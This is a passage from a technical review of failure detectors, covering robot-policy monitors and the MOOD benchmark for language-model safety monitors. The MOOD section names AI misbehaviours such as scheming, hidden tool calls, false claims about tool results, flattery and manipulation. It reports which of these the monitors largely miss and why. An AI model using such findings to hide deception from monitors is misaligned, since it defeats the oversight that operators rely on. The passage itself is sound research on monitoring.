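Li and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only the number of steps since the start of the run. It raises an alarm when that number passes a limit set from successful runs. This can work well because a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one often continues until time runs out. In PushT, every failed run lasted the full 38 steps.

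The step counter had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on PushT, against 0.71 for FIPER. It also did better on sorting (0.73 against 0.66) and the chair task (1.00 against 0.97), and the two tied at 0.85 on the pretzel task. FIPER was clearly better only on stacking, where it scored 0.73 and the counter scored 0.50 because it never raised an alarm. A high balanced accuracy on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a detector responds to anything in the scene or the plans.

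It is harder to score well on timestep-wise accuracy by waiting, and the counter was never significantly better than FIPER on that measure. FIPER also does more than measure time, because on every task except the chair, most of its correct alarms came before successful runs would normally have ended. The counter's advantage on PushT came mostly from raising fewer false alarms.

To remove the effect of run length, Li and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit and counted only alarms raised by then. The step counter scores exactly 0.5 on this test. FIPER scored 0.53 on PushT, 0.55 on sorting, 0.60 on stacking and 0.67 on the pretzel task. The novelty check alone did at least as well on sorting and stacking. FIPER therefore gives some early warning on some tasks, but much less than its overall accuracy suggests.

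The same problem affects Sentinel's results. On ten versions of PushT, a step counter using Sentinel's alarm rule scored between 0.89 and 1.00, and no version of STAC was reliably better. STAC adds up its shifts from the start of the run, so its total grows with time even when nothing is wrong.

### When failures are rare

About 55% of FIPER's test rollouts were failures. With 91% of failures caught and 35% of successes flagged, about three quarters of the alarms in such a set would be correct. A robot in regular use should fail much less often.

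Suppose 1% of rollouts fail. In 10,000 rollouts, FIPER would flag 91 of the 100 failures and 3,465 of the 9,900 successes, so 91 of its 3,556 alarms, or about 2.6%, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to about 0.9%.

The stricter constant threshold would help only a little. It would flag 59 failures and 1,287 successes, so 4.4% of its alarms would be correct. With the time-varying threshold and the either-score rule, about 1.1% of alarms would be correct, which is hardly better than stopping runs at random.

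These estimates assume that successful runs in regular use resemble those in the tests, many of which took place under changed conditions. The false-alarm rate might be lower in a factory where little changes. The FIPER paper acknowledges that the method's accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

### Newer robot policies

FIPER's tests used policies trained for a single task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied large pretrained models that perform many tasks. They argue that unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign that such a policy will fail.

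Their alternative again uses ensemble disagreement. They fine-tune two copies of a pretrained policy on the same data in different random orders. The method then gives both copies the same movement, partly generated from noise, and measures how differently they would adjust it. If both have learned that a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, they should adjust the movement similarly, so the disagreement stays low.

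Across PushT, a set of simulated household tasks and three real tasks, this method had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for logpZO and 0.61 for action-chunk entropy. It wrongly flagged 19% of successes, while logpZO flagged 42% and FIPER's novelty check flagged 46%. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER's two checks only separately, so the results don't show how the joint rule would have done.

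On the real tasks, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each round of planning. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy there from 0.73 to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds. But all the copies start from the same pretrained model, so they may share its confident errors.

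## Failure probes inside vision-language-action models

Running a second copy of a large policy takes memory and time, and so does sampling many plans. But a vision-language-action model already computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each movement. Language-model researchers had found that a probe, a small classifier trained on such activations, can help detect false statements. Robot researchers borrowed the idea. They run the robot many times, record its activations and whether each run succeeded, and train a probe to predict failure.

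These models also gave researchers a reason to rely less on novelty. FAIL-Detect and FIPER need a separate detector for each task, which is impractical for a robot that takes instructions in plain language. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a probe meant to work across tasks, reports that such robots succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. A novelty alarm would therefore interrupt many attempts that were going to succeed.

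### How SAFE turns activations into an alarm

SAFE reads the activations in the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into a movement, and combines them into one embedding per planning step, for example by averaging. A small two-layer network then gives each embedding a number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds up these numbers during the rollout. If the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Another version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

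Each rollout has only one label, which records whether it failed. Training pushes the network's output toward 1 at every step of a failed rollout and toward 0 at every step of a successful one. If a robot moves normally for 20 seconds and then drops a pot, those 20 seconds still count as failure.

The alarm threshold is a conformal band that changes during the run, much like the one in FAIL-Detect. SAFE calibrated the band on successful rollouts of tasks the probe had seen in training, so the bound on false alarms applies only to those tasks.

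The team also dealt with the problem that let a step counter beat FIPER. For LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, it cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one. On the real robot, all rollouts of a task ran for the same time, even after the robot had succeeded, so the scores there may partly reflect whether the task was already finished.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

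The table gives the AUROC of three scores, which is the chance, in percent, that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50. The first figure in each pair is for seen tasks and the second is for unseen tasks. The distance score also uses labeled failures, because it measures whether an embedding is closer to past failures than to past successes. The last score uses no labels and measures how much the gripper commands vary among ten sampled plans.

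| Policy and test | SAFE, two-layer network | Distance in embeddings | Gripper variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 / 73.5 | 67.1 / 69.5 | 61.8 / 64.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 / 80.4 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 76.8 / 74.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 75.8 / 70.3 | 77.2 / 75.2 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 89.5 / 84.8 | 90.2 / 71.3 | 69.2 / 69.3 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 86.8 / 64.2 | 80.2 / 59.5 | not tested |

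On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78.0, the distance score 73.9 and gripper variation 70.8. Labeled failures helped on average, but most of SAFE's lead over gripper variation comes from SimplerEnv. On LIBERO-10 with π0, gripper variation, which needs no labels, was slightly better than SAFE. The results also varied a lot with the choice of unseen tasks, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points for SAFE in simulation.

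The most worrying result is that SAFE's score on the real robot fell from 86.8 on seen tasks to 64.2 on unseen ones, and no other method did better. The team used 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and kept three of the tasks for testing.

A likely reason is that the simulated failures were much alike. When the team plotted the activations of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, failures from different tasks fell in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". But in most of these failures, the arm became unstable and swung out of the camera's view. A probe that detects this in seven tasks will probably detect it in an eighth. The real tasks were more varied, and their successes and failures did not separate clearly in the plot. The team suggests this is because those failures had no common meaning.

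SAFE can raise alarms very early. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first timestep. The robot had done very little by then, so the probe must have been responding mainly to the task or the starting scene, not to a mistake. Such an alarm is still useful, but it resembles a forecast that this kind of attempt tends to fail.

The false-alarm bound did not hold reliably on unseen tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

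### Labeling the moment of failure

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object that SAFE's labels teach the probe to treat normal movement before a mistake as failure. They went through rollouts frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from the task and, if it recovered, when it did so. A robot that freezes for a while and then succeeds is therefore labeled as failing while it is frozen. These labels come closer to marking departures from human behavior than outcome labels do, although the standard is still progress on the task.

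Because this labeling is slow, FailureSpot starts with approximate labels computed from the robot's actions. These labels are high when successive plans disagree or the movements are large. After the detector is trained on them, a person labels only the rollouts for which its predictions are least certain. In the main test, these were 15% of the rollouts, or at most 23 per policy.

The test used LIBERO-10 with only three seen tasks and seven unseen ones, a harder split than SAFE's. With π0, FailureSpot's two-layer network scored an AUROC of 90.5 on individual moments of unseen tasks, compared with 76.6 for SAFE's, and 81.8 on whole rollouts, compared with 67.7. With π0-FAST, its lead over the best rival was under two points on both measures. With OpenVLA, it scored 50.3 on whole rollouts, no better than guessing, and its LSTM version scored 56.1, slightly below SAFE's 57.2. Ma and colleagues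 suggest that the OpenVLA results are weak because the model outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

On unseen tasks, a two-layer network trained only on the approximate labels scored 73.7 with π0-FAST but 30.4 with π0 and 38.2 with OpenVLA. Scores below 50 mean that the detector usually rated failures as safer than successes. The different ways these models fail may explain the gap. π0-FAST often swings its arm, which produces large, inconsistent movements. π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp and OpenVLA tends to freeze, so their failures can look calm and consistent. A few hand-labeled rollouts fixed the problem for π0 but not for OpenVLA.

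### Training on the steps before a failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their probe, VLA-TuG, learns to flag every step up to the failure and ignores everything after it. They reason that a probe needs to learn what a rollout looks like before it fails, and that training on activations from after the mistake teaches it to recognize rollouts that have already failed. They used Gemini, a vision-language model, to identify the failure times from video for about one cent per failed rollout.

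VLA-TuG reads activations from a layer in the part of the model that processes images and language. It averages them separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers, and passes the list to an LSTM. It also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object.

The researchers count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They average early recall, the share of failures detected this way, over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. If failures and successes lasted equally long, an alarm unrelated to the outcome would score 20 at most. The table shows the results on unseen tasks. The first three rows are for NVIDIA's GR00T policy on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark from which the researchers took 218 tasks.

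| Unseen test | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, two-layer network | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.4 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| New combinations of familiar parts | 41.2 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| New skills | 30.1 | 23.5 | 39.0 |
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T | 51.2 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Real robot | 25.1 | 20.2 | 25.8 |

According to the paper's summary, VLA-TuG improves early detection by "up to 30%" at matched false-alarm rates. This is a relative gain, from 30.1 to 39.0, and applies only to new skills, such as pressing a button when no training task involved one. Compared with SAFE's LSTM, VLA-TuG is 14% better on new combinations and 1% worse on new tasks. SAFE's two-layer network did better than its LSTM in both of those tests, and compared with that network, VLA-TuG is 2% better on new combinations and 5% worse on new tasks. On the real robot, VLA-TuG leads by less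 than one point, and that lead disappears if the labeled failure times are moved one second later.

The improvement on new skills is still substantial, and the timing of the labels seems to matter there. Training the same probe on every step of failed rollouts, as SAFE does, lowered its score from 39.0 to 21.6. Labeling a short window before the failure and everything after it lowered the score to 17.0. Naming the kind of failure did not help detection. Without that component and another that matched activations to text descriptions, the probe scored 43.6, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

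Ma and colleagues test whether a detector recognizes a failure in progress, while Podolinsky and colleagues test whether it warns beforehand, so the two papers' results don't contradict each other. In Podolinsky and colleagues' test, a reimplementation of FailureSpot scored only 19.6 on new skills.

### What "up to 86%" hides

Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to keep both false alarms below one limit and early recall above another. Their procedure tests candidate thresholds on calibration runs, much as *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* does, but a threshold must pass a test for each limit. With 80 successful calibration runs and a 15% limit on false alarms, for example, a threshold passes the false-alarm test only if it raises at most three false alarms. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure returns none.

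The summary reports that the bounds held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for baselines. The 86% is six runs out of seven and covers only the false-alarm limit. It excludes seven other runs in which the procedure found no acceptable threshold. In one of the two settings that reached 86%, the false-alarm limit and the early-recall target were both 15%, so an alarm that went off at random at the start of 15% of rollouts would meet both. In the other, with a limit of 30% and a target of 45%, the recall target was met in only four of the seven runs.

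The baselines are other ways to set the threshold, not other probes. The 21% is one baseline's best result for limits of 15% or more, and the other baseline reached 29%. With a 10% limit, the two baselines kept false alarms within bounds in 50% and 36% of runs, while the new procedure did not accept a threshold in any run.

Most of the advantage seems to come from stricter thresholds. With a nominal limit of 20%, the new procedure had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures early. An older method with a nominal limit of 10% had a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and caught 35.3%. The refusals are useful in their own right, because an engineer can learn from them before deployment that the probe can't meet the requested rates.

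A bound on both errors also gives a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. With a 20% limit on false alarms and a 35% target for early recall, the lower bound is 71% in the calibration data, where more than half of rollouts fail. If only 1% of rollouts failed, the same limits would guarantee 1.7%.

### Monitors without failure labels

Collecting failures on a real robot can be expensive or dangerous. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) avoid training on failures by making small random changes to the policy's weights. They create four altered copies, give them and the original the same input and starting noise, and measure the variance of the resulting movements. Where the policy has firmly learned what to do from demonstrations, these changes should hardly affect its movements.

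The fixed noise helps separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. At the fallen branch, ordinary sampling would produce some plans on each side. Copies that share noise should mostly produce plans on the same side if the policy has learned both options well.

Lee and Har tested the method on π0.5 in 6,000 simulated rollouts with moved objects, altered scenes or objects that looked different. Its average AUROC was 86.6, compared with 84.3 for action-chunk entropy, 81.4 for the variance of sampled actions and 73.6 for random network distillation. In one rollout, the alarm went off before the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be. But the results ranged from 64.0 to 96.1 across the 12 kinds of change, and the new method and entropy each came first in five.

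On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was then given a black one, random network distillation scored 94.8 and the new method scored 86.2. The new method also needs some labeled failures in practice, because Lee and Har chose the size of the weight changes by checking which size best separated failures from successes. On the real robot, the AUROC in this check was 75 for the best size and 40 for a size three times as large.

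Römer and colleagues' disagreement score also needs no labeled failures. It compares how two fine-tuned copies would adjust the same partly generated movement. The score adds up the squared differences between their adjustments over the steps from noise to movement, weighting each by s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the way to the finished movement. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at 90%. In theory, this weighting makes the total equal to the KL divergence between the two copies' distributions of movements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failure data either. It combines the distance between the current activations and those from the fine-tuning data with a check that successive plans agree.

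The results above can't be used to rank these three methods against SAFE, because the tests differ. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared SAFE on LIBERO-10 with several detectors that don't learn from failures. With π0, random network distillation had a balanced accuracy of 0.874, SAFE's two versions 0.871 and 0.869, and FIPER 0.866, so labeled failures brought no visible benefit. With OpenVLA, FIPER reached 0.808 and SAFE at best 0.687, but FIPER's alarms came very late. On a measure that rewards early alarms, SAFE scored 0.622 and FIPER 0.559. The paper's own monitor, which learns from failures and predicts how the scene will look after the planned movement, scored 0.701.

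### A robot that stops and learns

Uncertainty can also show which demonstrations to collect next. Römer and colleagues ask an expert for demonstrations of the tasks and starting positions where their copies disagree most. On three real tasks, this raised average success from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

*“Self-reflective” Robot Recognizes Its Limitations* (Technische Universität München, 2026) describes a system from the same group that uses uncertainty for both purposes. When its uncertainty is high, the robot stops and waits. A researcher then works through the movement with it, and the team retrains the model on that situation. Römer says this reduces the training needed by up to 20%. To preserve old skills, the team stores each new one in an adapter, a separate set of added weights. The system selects the adapter that fits the task.

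The announcement gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how often the robot stops unnecessarily or continues when it should stop. The system could also have the loop that Haridas and colleagues suspected in DADAgger, in which confident errors never get corrected.

### Kinds of failure that nobody labeled

A probe trained on labeled failures can recognize a mistake even when the policy makes it confidently, provided that the training data includes similar mistakes. Its results on familiar failures are therefore little evidence of how it would handle a new kind. Uncertainty scores don't require earlier examples of a failure, but they miss confident mistakes.

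The published tests hold out tasks instead. SAFE held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, and FailureSpot held out seven. VLA-TuG went furthest by holding out whole skills, and its early recall fell from 67.8 on seen tasks to 39.0 on the held-out skills. A score based on distance to past failures and successes fell from 71.2 to 15.9. STAC, which uses no labels, fell only from 24.6 to 21.5, but its recall was already low on seen tasks.

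None of these tests deliberately holds out a kind of failure. Holding out a skill might do so by accident, since a failure such as not pressing a button can occur only in tasks with buttons. But the average over eight skills doesn't show how the probe handled such cases. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes SAFE-CAST, a successor to SAFE that adds sets of contrasting images and instructions to training and calibration. This addresses changes in the robot's surroundings, which may or may not bring new kinds of failure.

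Podolinsky and colleagues have already released data that would allow a direct test. Their 3,180 simulated rollouts have each failure labeled by type. On LIBERO-X, 37% of the 1,258 failures involved the wrong object. Someone could train a probe without those roughly 465 rollouts and see whether it still flags them. This would be a demanding test, because a robot can reach for the wrong cup as smoothly and consistently as for the right one.

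## MOOD: out-of-distribution detectors on language-model conversations

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, a benchmark for language-model safety monitors. The researchers left seven kinds of misbehavior out of the monitors' training data, then measured how often the monitors caught each one.

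Language models begin as imitators, first learning to predict text that people wrote. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, this teaches them to simulate the many characters in that text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing its human-like nature. Anthropic is less confident that this will still hold as the later training gets longer and more intensive.

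A detector fitted to MOOD's reference set measures how far a new conversation is from approved machine responses, not from human behavior. The set consists of safe training conversations in which a language model generated the responses and another model judged how harmful they were. People flatter each other and claim to have finished jobs that they haven't, so a perfect imitator of human text would sometimes do the same. MOOD would count this as misbehavior, even though the imitator had zero action deviation.

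### Seven kinds of misbehavior left out of training

Commercial monitors have been trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure they haven't seen, and any new one soon becomes training data for the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. This set had no examples of the seven kinds of failure, though the underlying language models had probably read about most of them during their original training.

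In four of the kinds, the prompts are unfamiliar. These are jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), false claims about what a software tool did, tool calls that the assistant hides from the user, and insecure code. The other three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar responses, in which the assistant schemes in its written reasoning toward a concealed harmful aim, flatters the user extravagantly, or steers the user toward harmful decisions.

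The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% (about 22) of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. They measured the false-alarm rate on those same conversations, so the 1% is not a conformal guarantee for new ones.

MOOD also used a language model to check the training data for examples of the seven kinds. The model found matches in at most 4% of conversations for six kinds and 7.8% for controlling responses. Most matches were errors by the checker, but controlling responses may be the least novel of the seven.

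### Four ways to score a conversation

The basic monitor is a safety classifier, a language model fine-tuned to predict whether a conversation is unsafe. The first detector is an ensemble of five such classifiers. It uses the highest of their scores, so one high score is enough to flag a conversation.

The second detector uses perplexity, which is high for improbable text. The researchers trained a model to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in safe conversations. Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p), where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

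The third detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from the average for safe training conversations, relative to how much the safe ones vary. The squared distance is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), where z is the conversation's activation vector, μ is the average vector for safe conversations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together.

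Suppose there were only two activations, which vary independently around 0 with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A conversation at (3, 0) is 3/3 = 1 standard deviation from the average, and one at (0, 3) is 3/0.5 = 6. Both points are 3 units from the center, but only the second is unusual. The method assumes that safe conversations form a single cluster, so if they form two, it can treat the empty space between them as familiar. *Rainproof* (2022) illustrates this problem with models that generate text.

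For the fourth detector, the researchers gave a language model written rules and asked how certain it was that a conversation complied with them. They also asked it to rate compliance from 0 to 100, as an alternative to the safety classifier.

They combine a detector with the classifier by multiplying the detector's score by a weight λ and adding the result to the classifier's score. They use the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice does not depend on the held-out kinds. For example, suppose λ is 0.1, the alarm threshold is 3, and the classifier gives two conversations the same score of −5, which indicates that they are safe. If their Mahalanobis distances are 60 and 95, the combined scores are 1 and 4.5, and only the second triggers the alarm.

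### What the monitors caught

The table shows recall, in percent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The last three columns are for the classifier combined with one or both detectors.

| Conversations | Classifier alone | Ensemble of five | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
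| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling responses | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

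The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which all five monitors catch about equally well. On the seven held-out kinds alone, the classifier's recall is 31.3% and the ensemble's is 29.5%. Adding both detectors to the classifier raises its recall to 39.2%, so the best monitor still misses about three fifths of this misbehavior.

Most of the improvement was on jailbreaks and scheming. On insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools, no method exceeded 14.7%. The model that rated compliance reached that figure on hidden tool calls, but its overall average was only 18.2%.

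The benefit also depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. At a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At a limit of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. Small differences mean little here, because the paper's averages at the 1% limit differ by up to two points between this comparison and its main results.

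### Why some kinds went unnoticed

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few odd ones change it little. If a model gives every token in a 100-token conversation a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. It rises only to 2.7 if five of those tokens instead have a probability of one in a thousand, but to 4.6 if 60 of them have a probability of one in eight. Extravagant flattery resembles the 60-token case because it fills the whole response with unusual words. Deception about tools is closer to the five-token case. When an assistant says it has created a playlist after the software returned an error, its sentence is ordinary, and only the short error message before it is out of place.

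Adding perplexity lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception, probably because tool calls follow a rigid format. This makes much of the text easy to predict, which lowers the combined score. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues' image models assigned a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

Earlier work had found perplexity unreliable for generated text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The perplexity of its summaries was higher for an unfamiliar article than for a familiar one only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance of the summaries' embeddings was higher for the unfamiliar article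 94% of the time.

Scoring a conversation by its most suspicious part might prevent the dilution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this with probes of internal activations, using the highest-scoring token so that a long text does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage. The same rule might not suit perplexity, since a single rare name could trigger an alarm.

The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen2.5 classifier, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling responses lay near the same line, so they looked fairly familiar, and adding the distance helped less with them. The classifier had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations, which required preserving few other differences, just as the task of Li and colleagues' image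 classifier did not require distinguishing dogs from cats.

This collapse is only part of the explanation, because activations from the original language model, before safety training, gave an average recall of at most 40.0%, compared with 44.8% for the classifier's activations at the last token. Since the method measures distance from safe conversations only, conversations toward the unsafe end of the line also count as distant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the classifier's safety judgment twice rather than from detecting novelty.

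The ensemble failed because its members' scores were highly correlated, as expected from classifiers that share a pretrained model and training data. If all five rate a conversation as safe, so does the ensemble, which takes the highest of their scores.

The model that rated compliance had zero recall on every kind of misbehavior in five of the six language models tested. Feng and colleagues note that it occasionally gave safe conversations low ratings, so they had to use a very strict threshold. Coarse ratings probably made this worse. If 2% of safe conversations receive the worst possible rating, flagging that rating would exceed the 1% limit, so the monitor can't flag anything.

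Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found this coarseness in nine language models that answered yes-or-no questions and stated their confidence. The stated confidence ranked answers well by reliability, but it allowed only 1 to 13 distinct thresholds, depending on the model and questions. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a remedy for models that reveal their token probabilities. It averages over the digits the model might have written instead of using only the stated number. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630.

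### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless input. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The same Mahalanobis monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

If 1% of harmless conversations were in Swahili, they could roughly double the number of false alarms an operator has to review. Out of 100,000 harmless conversations, the monitor would flag about 990 of the 99,000 familiar ones and 984 of the 1,000 Swahili ones. Adding the model's stated uncertainty to the classifier, instead of the Mahalanobis distance, would avoid most of the extra false alarms. That monitor flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but it improved average recall by less than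 the Mahalanobis distance did, from the classifier's 38.8% to 41.2%.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. The false-alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose safe English conversations have a variance of only 0.0001 in the direction that separates English from Swahili, and Swahili conversations lie 1 unit away in that direction. The squared distance of the Swahili conversations is then 1/0.0001 = 10,000. Adding 20 of them to 40,000 English ones raises the variance by about 20/40,000 = 0.0005, to 0.0006, which lowers the squared distance to about 1,700.

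This also suggests why the repair may not extend to unforeseen kinds of novelty. The extra Swahili examples make the detector more tolerant in one direction, but another language or an unusual document format may differ in other directions. The paper does not test whether the examples reduce false alarms on anything besides Swahili. They may not, since the best directions in Li and colleagues' image tests varied with the kind of novelty.

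Feng and colleagues respond that developers can review false alarms and add the harmless conversations to the training data. This is reasonable for new kinds of conversation that keep recurring, such as those in a new language or about a new product feature. The reviewer must be able to tell that the conversations are harmless, which in this case requires reading Swahili. The approach is less useful for one-off events, which never supply 20 examples. Every new kind of harmless conversation will also still cause a burst of alarms before anyone can add it.

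By making the detector less likely to flag Swahili, the repair could also make it miss harmful Swahili conversations. The benchmark contains no such conversations, so it cannot test for this. Their absence also makes the classifier's perfect record on harmless Swahili hard to interpret, since a classifier that could not recognize harm in Swahili would have the same record.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report better results across languages in *Trust The Typical*. They trained a detector on safe English text only. It compares a new text's embeddings with those of its nearest neighbors among the safe examples. In tests on toxic text in 14 languages, it gave a harmful text a higher score than a safe one about 98% of the time in every language. But the safe test texts came from the same collection as the English training data, so a detector that flagged all German text would have done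 just as well on German. On harmless English prompts that look risky, the detector's two versions had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% when set to catch 95% of harmful prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues also found that their detector did no better than chance on HH-RLHF, the collection that supplied MOOD's prompts. They treated the responses people had preferred as familiar and the rejected ones as unfamiliar. The preferred responses already contained a lot of toxic language, so the two groups were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers conclude that their method depends on carefully chosen safe examples.

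### More varied training data

Developers could instead train the classifier on more kinds of misbehavior and hope that it generalizes. To test this, Feng and colleagues held out each of the seven kinds in turn, trained a classifier on the original data plus the other six, and measured its recall on the held-out kind. For comparison, they trained six classifiers, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If the held-out kind resembles one of the six, recall should rise with both approaches.

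With Gemma 2 9B, a single classifier trained on all six kinds caught 82% of scheming and 41% of hidden tool calls, while the separate classifiers caught 58% and 24%. On the other kinds, it did about as well as the separate classifiers or somewhat worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps detect some failures but is not dependable.

The paper's comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six separate classifiers has a 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the combined classifier flags 1%. The combined classifiers' average recall on the seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both detectors. Part of this lead comes from the similarity between the two kinds of tool deception. Without those two kinds, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%. For developers who can get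 them, varied examples therefore seem at least as useful as novelty detectors. The paper does not test the two remedies together.

### Twenty times the size

The summary of the MOOD paper says that adding novelty detection improves recall more than using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. The comparison uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter classifier alone. The smaller version therefore achieves about the same recall with much less computation, even though the perplexity detector requires a second small model.

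However, the lead is under one percentage point and depends on the results for scheming. The small classifier caught 35.8% of scheming without any detectors, while the large one caught 24.8%. Over the other six held-out kinds, the large classifier is slightly ahead, at 29.1% against 27.6% for the small one with both detectors.

The result also does not hold for Gemma 2. With both detectors, the 2-billion-parameter version reached 34.8% recall, well below the 40.4% that the 27-billion-parameter classifier reached alone. Recall with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings, since they used the same ones for every size.

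They expect the improvement with size in Qwen2.5 to continue in the much larger models that companies use. Qwen2.5's average recall rose with size, with or without detectors, but recall did not rise for every kind of misbehavior. On insecure code, the classifier alone had a recall of 0.0% at all six sizes across the two families.

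## Language models standing in for survey respondents

Surveys are a rare case in which researchers can observe how the demonstrators respond to the same input as the model. A pollster can ask a thousand people the same question, and the share who choose each option estimates the demonstrators' probability of choosing it. If a language model answers in their place, researchers can calculate its action deviation directly. But they need the human answers to do so, and the main reason to simulate respondents is to avoid paying for those answers. A useful monitor would therefore have to warn of deviation before people are surveyed.

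### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is half the distance that Cohen and colleagues use, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose people and a model answer a four-option question as follows.

| Option | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Agree | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
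| Disagree | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

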